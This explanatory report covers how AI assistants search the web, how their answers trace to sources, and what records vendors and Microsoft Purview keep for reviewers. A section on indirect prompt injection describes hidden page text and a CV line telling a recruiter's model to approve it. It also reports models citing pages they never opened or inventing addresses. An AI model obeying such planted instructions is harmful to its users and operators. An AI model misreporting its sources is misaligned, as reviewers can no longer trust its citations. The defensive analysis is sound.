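# Web search by language models: tracing answers to their sources, and the risks of reading untrusted pages

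## How a language model searches the web

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its knowledge comes from its training text, so it has gaps and stops at a certain date. Web search is the usual remedy. The model sends queries to a search engine and writes an answer using the user's question and text from the web. The answer includes citations, which are links that present a page as the source of a statement.

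Suppose an employee asks the company's AI assistant whether a regulator has ever fined a certain supplier. The model behind the assistant runs 2 searches, receives 20 results, opens 3 pages and cites 2 of them. These numbers are typical. Four parties affect the answer. The model developer trains the model and often runs the search tool as well. A search provider keeps an index of the web and ranks the results. The operator, here the employer or its software vendor, builds the assistant on top of the model and the tool. Website owners choose what their servers send to whoever requests a page.

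### Origins

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a program called a retriever scored the passages for relevance and picked the best few. A language model then read the question with each passage separately. The system combined the model's output probabilities across passages, weighted by the retriever's scores, to produce a single answer. The method was attractive because people can read and replace passages, whereas facts stored in a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are hard to inspect or revise.

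A year later Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, replaced the fixed collection of documents with the live web. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to issue commands to search Bing, click links, find phrases, scroll and quote passages. The quotes were saved in a list of references. When browsing ended, the model received only the question and those quotes, and wrote its answer from them. Readers could use the list to see the web text behind an answer.

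Consumer products followed, among them Perplexity in 2022, Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, and Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search in 2024. Model developers now also sell search as a hosted tool, which the operator switches on in a request and the developer's servers run. These tools don't separate browsing from answering as WebGPT did. With Claude, the results of earlier searches remain part of the model's input for the rest of the conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Web search tool*.

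### From question to cited answer

| Step | In the supplier case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The question is about a specific company, so the model searches | Model developer, through training; operator, through instructions and settings |
| Writing queries | 2 queries | Model developer; the operator can cap the number |
| Returning results | 10 per query | Search provider; the operator can allow or block sites |
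| Opening pages | 3 pages | The model picks; website owners decide what to serve |
| Extracting and shortening text | A few thousand words, perhaps far fewer | Whoever runs the tool; the operator can set some limits |
| Writing the answer | 2 links | Model developer, through training; the operator controls the display |

A model with search switched on does not always search. Anthropic says Claude searches when a question depends on recent events, prices or organisations that may have changed, and answers directly when the facts are stable. Operators can make it search more or less readily through the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before every conversation. OpenAI lets the model decide by default but offers a setting that requires a search. Google's Gemini also judges whether a search would improve the answer. An assistant may therefore answer the supplier question from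 memory. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that 15.6% of answers written in search mode involved no website visit, according to the models' logs, though some of those logs looked incomplete.

A model that searches also writes the query, and its wording can affect the results. A supplier's name plus "fine" may bring up different pages from the name plus "enforcement action". According to Anthropic, a model typically needs one to three searches for a single fact and can need ten or more for a comparison. Each search result usually includes the page's address, its title and a short extract called a snippet. The search tool in *DeepPlanner* (2025), a research system, returns ten results per query. Commercial tools vary in how much text they attach. OpenAI lets operators choose a low, medium or high amount, but does not promise a number of words or sources.

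Only some of what the search engine returns reaches the model's context, which is all the text the model can see when it writes. In newer versions of the Anthropic tool, Claude can write and run a small program to filter the results, and only what passes the filter enters the context.

The model can then open pages. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the model searches for snippets, opens a full page, and finds an exact phrase within it. OpenAI offers its reasoning models the same three actions. The page-opening tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, in a user message, a search result or an earlier page. This restriction is for security, since a model that could compose any address could leak private data by including it in one. The tool may also return a stored copy, so the model may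 read an older version of the page.

Website owners control how their servers respond to a page request, and requests often fail. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) tried 7,293 pages with a simple program that downloads a page without running its scripts. The sample mixed popular sites with pages cited in a set of expert-checked answers. Servers refused 21.5% of the requests outright. Another 60.2% returned status 200, the web's code for success, but about a fifth of those (20.9%) lacked the main content and contained only an empty frame, a bot check, a block notice or an error page. Fewer than half of all attempts therefore produced the main content. The 20.9% is approximate, since a language model did most of the labelling and the rate was somewhat lower in a reviewed sample. Zhang did not test any vendor's tool, but Anthropic listed one of the same weaknesses in mid-2026,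 when its page-opening tool could not read sites that build their pages with JavaScript. A full browser can read such sites, but more slowly. In Zhang's test, the median page took 19.7 seconds with a full browser and 1.6 seconds with the simple download.

A fetched page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and most of that code is of no use to a reader. Even after removing about 96% of the script and styling code, *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) still counted roughly 9,000 tokens per page, too many for a system that reads dozens of pages. Tools therefore shorten the page. The tool in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) strips menus, footers and sidebars, then all links and images, and finally any fragment shorter than ten words. The last rule is sensible for most pages, but it could delete a table entry reading "Fine: €400,000",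 which is what the employee wanted to know.

Other systems shorten pages differently. Search-R1, an open-source agent that *Needle in the Web* (2025) examined, splits a page into pieces and passes on only those that overlap with the snippet. It sometimes missed the answer even when the right page was among its results. In *DeepPlanner*, a separate browsing agent reads the page and gives a summary to the model that writes the answer. The delivered text, meaning the exact web text that enters the model's context, can be a small part of the page, or none of it if the model receives only a summary.

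Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches links. Nakano and colleagues saw two problems with this step in 2021. Their training rewarded references that human raters would find convincing, which might not represent the evidence fairly. Citations also made the answers look more authoritative, so users might rely on them too much.

### Instructions and web text in one stream

By the time the model answers the employee, its context holds the operator's instructions, the question, search results, page text and the model's own working notes. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that all of this reaches the model as one stream of tokens, with tags marking each stretch as system instructions, user message, the model's reasoning or tool output. Web pages count as tool output, which the model is supposed to use as information without obeying any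 instructions in it. But in the models they probed, they found that a passage's style often outweighed its tag, so text that sounded like a user's request registered as one.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token from all the text before it. In his example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in outside content and a model may follow it as if its user had given it.

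Even when nobody is attacking the model, a regulator's notice and a supplier's press release reach it in the same form, in a single stream of text. The model has to work out how much to trust each from its wording and web address.

### Text that people cannot see

The text that a program extracts from a web page can differ from what a person sees in a browser, because the program reads the page's underlying code. MDN's *Node* reference page describes two standard ways to read this text. `textContent` returns the content of every element, including scripts and hidden parts of the page, while `innerText` takes styling into account and skips hidden elements. The choice between them determines whether a hidden paragraph reaches the model.

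Even the stricter method does not test whether a person could read the words, so it counts white letters on a white background as displayed. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting hidden prompts, calls matching the text to its background the most common trick. Other tricks place text far off the edge of the page or make it fully transparent. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) studied Office documents and found that extraction kept some text that is invisible to people and dropped some that they can see.

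Much hidden web text is harmless, such as collapsed menus or image descriptions for blind readers. But it still makes it harder for a reviewer, such as a compliance officer, to establish afterwards what an answer was based on. The model may have read text that the reviewer doesn't see when opening the cited page in a browser.

### Four sets of pages

How many pages does the supplier answer rest on? Someone could say 20, 3 or 2, and each number counts something different. Pages returned are those the search engine listed. Pages delivered are those with at least some text in the model's context. Pages cited have a link in the answer. Pages that influenced the answer are those without which it would have come out differently. Belonging to one set never guarantees belonging to another:

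| A page that is… | may not be returned | may not be delivered | may not be cited | may not be influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **returned** | – | A filter drops the result | The answer has no link to it | The model ignores the snippet |
| **delivered** | The employee pasted in the address | – | The model reads it and links elsewhere | It concerns another company |
| **cited** | The employee pasted in the address | The model made the address up | – | The statement came from memory |
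| **influential** | The employee pasted in the address | The model saw it in training, or another page repeats it | The model takes a fact from it and links elsewhere | – |

Snippets make it hard to count how many pages reached the model. In the supplier case, the model may have received a few lines from each of the 20 pages and longer text from 3, or text from fewer pages if a filter removed some or a website refused the request. The 2 pages it cited may not be among the 3 it opened, because a model can cite a page after seeing only a snippet. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked how many of the cited documents had been opened in 65 research reports per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%) and relied on snippets with a median length of 585 characters for the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 had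 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). These were long reports on research questions, and the results may differ for quick factual lookups.

Language models sometimes cite pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 4.8% of the web addresses cited by eight search-equipped models were invented, as were 10.7% of those cited by two deep research agents, which search many times to write a long report. OpenAI also notes that models often consult more sources than they cite.

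Influence is the hardest of the four to establish. One version of the 2020 design came with an estimate built in, because it computed the probability of each next word as a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

P(next word) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(next word | question, passage, words so far)

Lewis and colleagues could calculate from this how much each passage contributed to each word. In one example, a single passage contributed most as the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*. The passages then contributed about equally, apparently because the model could complete the title from what it had learned in training. On one set of questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, perhaps using clues in the passages for some and what the model had learned in training for others.

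Current search tools put all the retrieved text into one context, so the answer can't be broken down into a sum of contributions from each passage. To find out whether a page affected the answer, someone has to remove or alter the page, run the question again and see whether the answer changes.

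## What search tools report to the companies that use them

When the employee asks about the supplier, the operator's software sends the question to the model developer's API, the interface through which one program uses another. The API returns a response with named fields, one holding the answer and others describing the search behind it. Because the search ran on the developer's servers, those fields are nearly all the operator learns about it. A reviewer can't find more than this in the operator's files later, and may find less if nobody saved the response.

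Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document these fields on pages that carry no date, but the products named there give a rough one. Anthropic's page on web search uses an API version dated 21 October 2026, OpenAI's guide recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's covers Gemini 4 Argon, which puts all three in autumn 2026. This is what an operator receives from each:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
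| **Query** | Yes, unless the operator drops it | Usually | Yes, when the response includes search data |
| **Result list** | Address, title and page age of each result | Addresses only, and only on request | Older interface: supporting sources. Newer interface: none |
| **Pages opened** | Yes, through a separate fetch tool | Yes, with reasoning models, though the address is optional | No |
| **Delivered text** | Search: encrypted. Fetch: readable, but Claude may have read only part | Not by default; snippets on request, according to Microsoft | No |
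| **Cited passage** | Search: up to 150 characters. Fetch: the passage and its position, if the operator turns citations on | No | No |
| **Link from statement to source** | Citation attached to a stretch of the answer | Address, title and a position in the answer | Address, title and a range of the answer |
| **Time of retrieval** | Search: no. Fetch: yes | No | No, only the time of the whole response |

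At least by default, none of the three gives the operator a readable copy of the web text that the model read during an ordinary search.

### Anthropic's encrypted results

Anthropic's response gives the exact query for each search, followed by the results. Each result has the page's address, its title, the date the site was last updated, and a field called `encrypted_content`, which holds the substance of the result as a long string that the operator can't decode. If the employee asks a follow-up question, the operator's software has to send this string back unchanged, or the request fails. The API then decrypts the string and puts the search results back into Claude's context.

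So the operator may have saved the delivered text but be unable to read it. In principle, it could send the saved conversation back and ask Claude to quote the passage about fines from a particular result. But Claude might misquote it, and Anthropic doesn't say how long a saved string keeps working.

Only the citations in a search response show readable text from a source. Each one is attached to a specific part of the answer and gives the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited content, or roughly 25 words. That can be too little to check a claim. In Anthropic's own sample response, Claude states that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The excerpt confirms the birthday but cuts off partway through a list of Shannon's professions and doesn't give his birthplace. The article may well mention Petoskey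 further down, but the operator can't tell from the response whether Claude received that part.

The API returns an empty list when a search finds nothing and an error code when a search fails, for example because Claude has used up the searches the operator allows. It reports success for the request as a whole in both cases, so software that checks only the overall status will miss the failure. If the assistant then tells the employee that it found no fines, a reviewer will want to know whether the search found nothing or failed.

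### Results that Claude never read

Anthropic's basic search tool puts every result into Claude's context, so Claude receives the search text of every page on the result list. With what Anthropic calls dynamic filtering, Claude first uses a small program to sort the results, so the text of a listed page may not reach its context. Dynamic filtering has been the default since the version dated 9 February 2026.

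In the supplier case, the program might receive 20 results, keep the passages that contain both the supplier's name and the word "fine", and print them. Claude reads only what the program prints. This saves tokens, and the discarded material is usually irrelevant. But the program could discard a regulator's notice that uses the term "administrative penalty" instead of "fine", and Claude would never see it.

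By default, the response still lists all 20 results the search engine returned, which can be much more than Claude read. A field called `caller` identifies the program run that requested them. The response also contains the result of that run, but Anthropic's page on web search doesn't state whether the operator can read the program's printed text in that result.

Since the version dated 18 March 2026, the operator can also remove these nested results from the response by setting `response_inclusion` to "excluded". The API then leaves out both the query and the results of any search that a completed program run has used. Anthropic offers this for automated workflows that don't need the raw search content. The setting doesn't reduce the number of tokens Claude uses, because Claude reads the program's output either way. An operator that expects questions from a reviewer has good reason to keep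 the default, "full".

These choices appear in the request the operator sends, so a reviewer needs the request as well as the response. The same assistant could also leave different evidence depending on where the operator runs it, because only the basic tool without filtering is available on the version of Claude that Google manages in its own cloud and on deployments hosted on Microsoft's Azure.

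### Pages that Claude opens

Anthropic's separate fetch tool provides much better evidence. According to Anthropic, the response contains the page's address, its full readable text and a `retrieved_at` time. For a PDF, it contains the file itself. Citations are off by default here, but if the operator turns them on, each gives the start and end position of the cited passage in the returned text. A reviewer can then find the sentence about the fine and read the text around it.

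The documentation doesn't specify whether `retrieved_at` is the time of the original download or of Claude's request when the tool returns a stored copy. Anthropic has since added a version, dated 9 March 2026, that can bypass stored copies, and another that lets the operator leave material out of the response, as with search. Dynamic filtering also applies to opened pages, so Claude may have read only part of the recorded text.

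The larger problem is that in the reports Singha Roy and colleagues examined, Claude rarely opened the pages it cited. If it does the same in the supplier case, the operator will have encrypted text and a 150-character excerpt for most citations, and a readable page for very few.

### OpenAI's list of actions

OpenAI's response lists each search, opened page and phrase lookup as a separate `web_search_call` item with its own status, such as completed or failed. Only reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, open pages or look up phrases. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's tool on its Azure cloud with Bing as the search engine, says the model did not search if the response contains no `web_search_call` item.

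These actions can show what the model was looking for. If it opened the supplier's annual report and searched it for the word "penalty", the response would include the report's address and the word. It would not show whether the word appeared in the report, because no field records the result.

The list can also be incomplete. OpenAI says that search actions "usually (but not always)" include the queries. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the technical reference for the interface, lists the queries, the sources and the address of an opened page as optional. In *Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that 5 of 10 search actions came back with sources but no query. This shows that the problem occurs in practice, but one developer's output can't show how common it is.

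By default, the operator receives only citations, each with an address, a title and a position in the answer, but no text from the source. The operator can get a fuller list of sources by requesting it when it sends the question. OpenAI describes this as the complete list of addresses the model consulted. It doesn't define "consulted", which could mean that the model opened a page or only that the page appeared in search results. The list has no titles or snippets, and it also includes live data feeds for sports, weather and finance, which OpenAI marks with labels such as `oai-finance`.

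The operator can also request the "results" of a search call, which may be the most useful option for a reviewer. OpenAI explains this option only for image searches in its guide, and lists it without a description in its technical reference. Microsoft says that on Azure the option returns the snippets the model consulted, provided the operator uses a reasoning model. If it works the same way on OpenAI's own service, an operator could keep a readable copy of part of the delivered text, but not the text of opened pages.

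Even the position of a citation is slightly ambiguous. The technical reference defines it by the citation's first and last characters in the message, which suggests that the range covers only the link. The guide, which describes an older interface, says the range marks where the answer used the source. If the range covers only the link, a reviewer has to guess whether the link supports the preceding clause, the whole sentence or the paragraph.

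OpenAI also lets the operator choose between live and stored pages. By default the tool can fetch live content, but with `external_web_access` turned off it uses only material already in its cache or index. Microsoft always keeps live access off on Azure. The description of a search action has no field for the age of a page's text or the time of retrieval. On Azure, an answer about a supplier could therefore be based on an old copy of the regulator's page, and nothing in the response would show this.

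OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface gives operators the least information about a search. Its search model always searches before it answers, but the operator receives only the answer and the addresses of the cited pages, not a full list of sources.

### Google's grounding metadata

Google uses "grounding" to mean basing a model's answer on retrieved sources, and its older interface returns metadata with grounded answers. Google's *GroundingMetadata* defines the parts of this metadata, which include the search queries, "chunks" and "supports". The chunks are the supporting sources, but a web chunk contains only the page's address, title and domain, not an excerpt. Each support marks a range of the answer and gives the numbers of the chunks that back it up.

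In a sample response from Google, the answer about Chicago's weekend weather has three sentences. One support links the sentence about temperatures to a single source, and another links the sentence about rain to two. The opening sentence, which predicts partly cloudy weather, has no source. One of the two sources is a Google results page for Chicago's weather, so anyone who opens it later will see a different forecast.

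Google measures the ranges in bytes, the units in which computers store text, and some symbols take more than one. The sentence about temperatures has 121 characters, but its range covers 129 bytes because each of its eight degree signs takes two. A euro sign takes three, so if the supplier answer mentions a fine of €400,000 and the operator's software counts characters, every later range will be off by two, and a source may seem to support the wrong words. This mistake is easy to make because Google's sample code for its newer interface cuts the answer by characters, although Google's reference for that interface also specifies bytes.

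The Chicago sample also includes confidence scores between 0 and 1, where a higher score means greater confidence that the source supports the claim. The temperature sentence scores 0.87, and the two sources for rain score 0.63 and 0.65. The sample comes from Gemini 2.0, but from Gemini 2.5 onwards the list of scores is empty, and Google tells developers to ignore it.

In another sample from the older interface, Google shows source addresses on a Google domain, with only "aljazeera.com" and "uefa.com" as titles. A reviewer would know which site each source was on, but would have to follow Google's link to find the article, and that link might no longer work.

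Google's newer interface, called Interactions, gives the publisher's own web address in its sample response. The sample contains the queries, a step labelled as the search result, and then the answer with its citations. The search-result step holds only the code for displaying search suggestions, which are links to a Google results page. Clicking one runs the search again and shows current results. The sample has no list of sources that the model found but did not cite, and no confidence scores. The only timestamps in the interface's reference documentation show when Google created and last updated the whole response.

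Sometimes the older metadata is missing. Google lists several reasons, including low source relevance and incomplete information in the model's response, and says that such an answer isn't grounded. The metadata may also be missing because Gemini classified the question as not needing a search. Without it, an operator may be unable to tell whether Gemini skipped the search or found nothing usable. The newer interface helps slightly, because its usage statistics can include a count of searches.

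### The supplier answer in three records

Suppose the assistant told the employee that the regulator had fined the supplier €400,000, and linked to the regulator's notice and a news article. The operator saved only the full response. A year later, a reviewer opens the notice and finds a fine of €40,000. Either the model got the figure wrong or the regulator has changed the page since.

With Anthropic's tool, the response would include the wording of both queries, the 20 pages the search returned and the 2 that Claude cited. If the 150-character excerpt includes "€400,000", the notice must have contained that figure when the tool collected it. If the excerpt ends too early, the reviewer can check the page's full text, provided Claude opened it with the fetch tool. Otherwise the figure is probably in the encrypted content, which the reviewer can't read. The update date listed with the result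 would be weaker evidence. If the notice now carries a later date, someone has edited it, though perhaps not the amount.

OpenAI's response would probably show that the model opened the notice. If the model also searched the page for "fine", this would suggest it was checking the right passage. But the response wouldn't contain the passage, so the reviewer couldn't tell whether the wrong figure came from the page or the model. A saved snippet might contain the amount, if the operator had requested snippets. Even then, the snippet could have come from an outdated copy, because the regulator might have corrected the notice before the employee asked.

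Google's response would include the search queries and link the sentence about the fine to the regulator's notice. That shows which page the system offered as support, but not whether Gemini was given the whole notice or only a few lines of it, or what figure appeared there. With current models, the response also wouldn't include a confidence score.

If the assistant answered that it found no fines, it may have had nothing to cite, so the reviewer's important evidence is in the pages the model didn't use. Anthropic's list of 20 titles could include "Penalty notice", which would show that the search found the page and that Claude either missed it or filtered it out. OpenAI's full source list could include the same page's address, but only if the operator had requested the list in advance. Google's newer interface would provide the queries and little else, and running them again might return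 different results from those the model received.

### When the operator supplies the text

All three developers can give operators readable source text when the documents are the operator's own. OpenAI's file search can return the text it retrieved from a file, along with a relevance score. Google's metadata has a text field for documents that come from a company's collection, but none for web pages. So there seems to be no technical obstacle to returning web text. The developers' documentation doesn't explain why web pages are treated differently, but copyright and contracts with search providers are plausible reasons.

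An operator can avoid this gap by running the search itself. Anthropic's *Search results* explains how to pass results to Claude in a standard form, with a source, a title and one or more blocks of text. The operator then has the exact text it gave Claude. If it turns on citations, each citation includes the full text of the cited block, instead of a 150-character excerpt, and numbers identifying the result and the block. Claude can cite only whole blocks, so an operator that splits a regulator's notice into one block per paragraph will get more precise citations than one that passes the notice as a single block.

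This takes more work because the operator needs its own search provider and has to open pages itself and handle the refusals, bot checks and empty pages that Zhang found. Whether the operator may store the text afterwards depends on its contract with that provider.

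## What a reviewer can reconstruct from workplace records

Many companies buy an assistant instead of building one. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and searches the web through Bing. A company that uses it doesn't receive the response fields that a developer gets, so a reviewer depends on the records Microsoft creates for compliance staff. These records cover the conversation well but contain little about the web pages used to answer.

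Suppose Copilot gave the employee the same answer about the supplier, reporting a fine of €400,000 and linking to the regulator's notice and a news article. The company then dropped the supplier. Six months later, the supplier complains that the fine was only €40,000, and a reviewer has to find out where the larger figure came from.

### The audit entry and the mailbox copy

A conversation with Copilot leaves traces in two places. One is the company's audit log, which covers activity across its Microsoft software. If auditing is switched on, Microsoft automatically adds an entry for each exchange with Copilot. An administrator can find these entries by searching for "Interacted with Copilot" in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal.

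The entry identifies the employee, the time and the app, and has a field for the model. It contains identification numbers for the prompt and the response, but not their text. (One of Microsoft's pages describes the field with these numbers as showing the prompts and responses themselves, but the published sample entries contain only the numbers.) If Copilot used the web, a field for plugins contains `BingWebSearch`. To find those conversations, the administrator has to export the entries as a spreadsheet and filter them.

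Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample entry for a December 2023 chat that used Bing. The entry has the `BingWebSearch` value, the two message numbers, a model name and one "accessed resource", a Word document on a company's internal site. It has no search query or public web page address. The overview defines accessed resources as files and documents in Microsoft 365. Microsoft's longer field guide also mentions "sites" but doesn't make clear whether these include public websites, so the reviewer shouldn't expect to find the regulator's notice among the accessed resources.

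Each accessed resource can carry a flag called `XPIADetected`, which shows whether Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection in it. If public web pages aren't listed as accessed resources, they won't have this flag.

The conversation is stored in the employee's mailbox, in a hidden folder that Microsoft doesn't intend employees or administrators to open directly. Compliance staff search it with eDiscovery, Purview's tool for collecting evidence in legal cases and investigations. According to Microsoft, the stored data includes the text the employee typed and the response's text, links and references. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) gives the same location for prompts in May 2026.

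The exact search queries are in the mailbox too. Each query to Bing is part of the metadata of Copilot's response, according to *Introducing greater transparency and control for web search queries*, a Microsoft blog post by alexpozin, suhelp and arishojaswi (2024). An administrator can download the eDiscovery results, open them in a text editor and search for `WebSearchQuery`, which appears next to the wording of the query. The message number in the audit entry identifies the right response. This is now easier for companies that use Purview's dashboard for AI data security, because Microsoft (2025) added a filter there that finds conversations with a web search and displays the queries.

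Employees can also see the queries in the list of links under an answer in Copilot Chat, but Microsoft removes them from the chat after 24 hours. The queries don't appear at all in the Copilot pane inside Word or PowerPoint. An employee who doubts the supplier answer the following week can no longer see what Copilot searched for, although an administrator can.

### Where the web text goes

None of these records includes the text that Copilot read. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot Chat sends a query of a few words to Bing, adds what Bing returns to the employee's prompt, and sends this "grounded prompt" to the language model. Microsoft stores the prompt and the response in the company's mailbox system before the answer reaches the employee. The document does not list the material from Bing among the things Microsoft stores.

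Microsoft is more explicit about a related case, in which an employee opens a web page in Edge, its browser, and asks Copilot Chat to summarise it. Copilot takes the text straight from the open page, sends no search query, and keeps no information from the page once the chat session ends. If the employee had used this method on the regulator's notice, the reviewer would have the request and the summary, but no query or page text.

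Uploaded files are different because Microsoft stores them in the employee's OneDrive, the company's file storage. An employee who saves the notice as a PDF and uploads it with the question therefore leaves a copy that a reviewer may later find. This only works if the employee already knows which page matters and nobody deletes the file, but it takes little effort and is a reasonable habit for questions with serious consequences.

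### How long the records last

Microsoft keeps the audit entries for 180 days by default, though the period depends on the company's licence and settings. In the supplier case, the reviewer looked for the entry after six months, which is 181 to 184 days, so under the default it would have expired a few days earlier.

The mailbox copy can last much longer or disappear much sooner. Microsoft gives no default retention period and leaves companies to set a policy. Closing a chat window only hides the conversation, but an employee may be able to delete the chat, and someone can request the deletion of an employee's entire Copilot history. If the company's policy retains messages, a deleted message moves to another hidden folder, where eDiscovery can still find it until the retention period ends.

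Deletion also takes longer than the configured period. In one of Microsoft's examples, a company sets Purview to delete messages after one day. A background job then takes up to seven days to move the message, the message stays in the second folder for at least a day, and the job can take another seven days to delete it, which makes up to 16 days in total. During that time an investigator can still find the message, even if the employee can't. An employee may also briefly still see a message that Microsoft has already marked for deletion. Microsoft therefore warns compliance staff not to judge from the app whether a record still exists.

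A 30-day policy would have deleted the supplier conversation months before the complaint. A legal hold on the mailbox suspends permanent deletion, but the company would have had to place it while the message still existed, and it had no reason to expect a dispute when the employee asked the question. If the employee has since left, Microsoft moves messages subject to retention into an inactive mailbox, which investigators can still search.

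Copilot's search queries are part of the response's metadata, so they are presumably kept as long as the response. A company that keeps Copilot conversations for several years should therefore also have the exact queries from those years, which may be more than it can get from other assistants.

### Conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Purview can also store conversations with some products from other companies. Microsoft lists ChatGPT Enterprise among the AI apps a business may have adopted, and puts the ordinary ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek in a group of other apps. Claude isn't listed by name, but a general category for AI apps registered with Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, may cover a company's Claude account.

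For other companies' products, such as ChatGPT, a company must take the extra step of setting up a collection policy that captures the content of conversations. Without one, Purview will have no prompts and responses to retain, whereas Copilot doesn't require this step. Microsoft charges by the number of audit entries for these products and keeps the entries for 180 days. A company that never turned on these paid features can't use Purview's audit log to look up an old ChatGPT conversation.

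| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT or Gemini through Purview |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit entries** | Automatic if auditing is on; 180 days by default | Only with paid logging; 180 days |
| **Prompt and answer** | In the employee's mailbox | In the employee's mailbox, if a collection policy captures them |
| **Exact search queries** | Stored with the answer | Not described |
| **Text of web pages** | Not among the stored items | Not described |

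The queries are probably missing because of how Purview collects data. For products outside the company's own systems, it can record what passes through the employee's browser or network. The searches run on the developers' servers, so a tool that monitors the browser would capture the question and the finished answer with its links, and perhaps nothing in between. A fuller record would have to come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

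### Different terms for search queries

Copilot sends its web queries to Bing, outside the part of Microsoft's business that holds the conversation. Microsoft handles prompts and answers as a data processor, meaning on the company's behalf and under the company's Data Protection Addendum. It handles the Bing queries as a data controller, which makes Microsoft itself responsible for how it treats them. The addendum doesn't apply to these queries, and neither does the EU Data Boundary, under which Microsoft keeps European customers' data in the region, or Microsoft's compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

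The main contract for the queries is the Microsoft Services Agreement, which is between Microsoft and each employee, not the employer. But the employer's contract, the Product Terms, adds some protections and takes precedence where the two conflict. Microsoft promises not to use the queries to improve Bing, train foundation models or build advertising profiles, and to treat them as the customer's confidential information. It also removes the names of the user and the company before it sends a query.

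That last step hides who is asking, but the query can still reveal what the question is about. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee asks Copilot what a coworker decided about shipping a product, and Copilot sends Bing a query with the coworker's name, the words "decision about shipping" and the product's name. Copilot finds nothing on the web and gets the answer from the company's own files, but by then it has sent the query to Bing. In another, an employee asks Copilot to compare an internal strategy document with a competitor's public announcements. Copilot picks out "clean energy policy" as a theme of the document and puts it in the query.

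The supplier question is fairly safe, because many people might search for a company's name and the word "fine". A question about a planned acquisition is riskier. In Microsoft's example, an employee mentions a possible takeover of a company called Fabrikam, and Copilot searches only for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", so the word "acquisition" stays inside Microsoft 365. But the model writes the query, and Microsoft does not promise that the model will always leave out the sensitive part. If a prompt is very short, the query may contain all of it.

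It is also unclear how long Bing keeps a query. Two readers asked alexpozin and colleagues about this in the comments below their post, but the published comments contain no reply. The company can therefore find and delete its own copy in the mailbox without knowing whether Bing still has one.

Web search is usually on by default, except for US government customers on Microsoft's Government Community Cloud. Companies with strict confidentiality duties can turn it off for everyone or for particular groups. Microsoft (2026) also scheduled a narrower control for release between March and June 2026, which checks prompts for sensitive types of information and keeps them out of web searches. This may work well for information with a recognisable format, such as a card number, but it seems less likely to catch a supplier's name that is sensitive only because of an unannounced deal.

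### What the contracts let a company store

A company that builds its own assistant can save the answers itself, but the search provider's contract may restrict this. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search*, last updated in November 2025, apply to products that customers build with Bing through Microsoft's business services. They don't mention Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Microsoft stores the answers.

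Under these terms, a customer may copy, store or archive Bing's output only as far as copyright law permits and only "as an integrated part of its own work product". The work product must not serve as a substitute for Bing. Microsoft's examples of substitutes include a database of Bing output and the use of Bing's links for crawling or scraping.

A due diligence report on the supplier that quotes the assistant's answer and its links fits this wording well. It is less clear whether a log of every answer the assistant has given does. The log is kept to preserve evidence, so it doesn't compete with Bing, and a company could argue that its compliance files are work product. But the log is also a database of Bing output, and the terms have no exception for record-keeping. Microsoft may collect the requests and the results it returned, but the terms describe no way for the customer to get a copy.

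Google Cloud, Google's division for business customers, has more specific terms for "Grounding with Google Search". These terms have become more generous since the first preview version, the April 2024 *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*. Google Cloud had made most of the changes to customers' storage rights by December 2025.

| | April 2024 preview | December 2025 | July 2026 |
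|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers kept to improve how the product displays them** | 30 days, text without links | 2 years | 2 years |
| **Answers kept in a user's chat history** | 6 months, text without links | 2 years | 2 years |
| **Answers kept to comply with the law** | No exception | The minimum time necessary | The minimum time necessary |
| **Google's own copies** | Prompts, context and answers, for no stated period | Prompts, context and answers, for 30 days | Queries and context not linked to a customer, for up to 3 days |

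Under the 2024 terms, a reviewer could have found a stored answer without any of its sources, because the customer wasn't allowed to keep the links. The current terms let the customer keep the links with the answer. Google's own copies are now of almost no use to a reviewer, because they expire after three days and Google can't match them to a customer. This change is good for privacy, but it leaves only the customer able to keep a lasting record.

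The two-year allowance isn't really meant for reviewers either. It covers chat histories kept so that users can look back at their own chats, and work on how the product displays answers. A compliance officer who reads an employee's history to investigate a complaint is using it for neither purpose. The exception for legal compliance fits better if a law or regulation requires the company to keep the record. A bank with a statutory duty to document its supplier checks could probably rely on it, but a company that keeps records only because of its internal policy probably couldn't.

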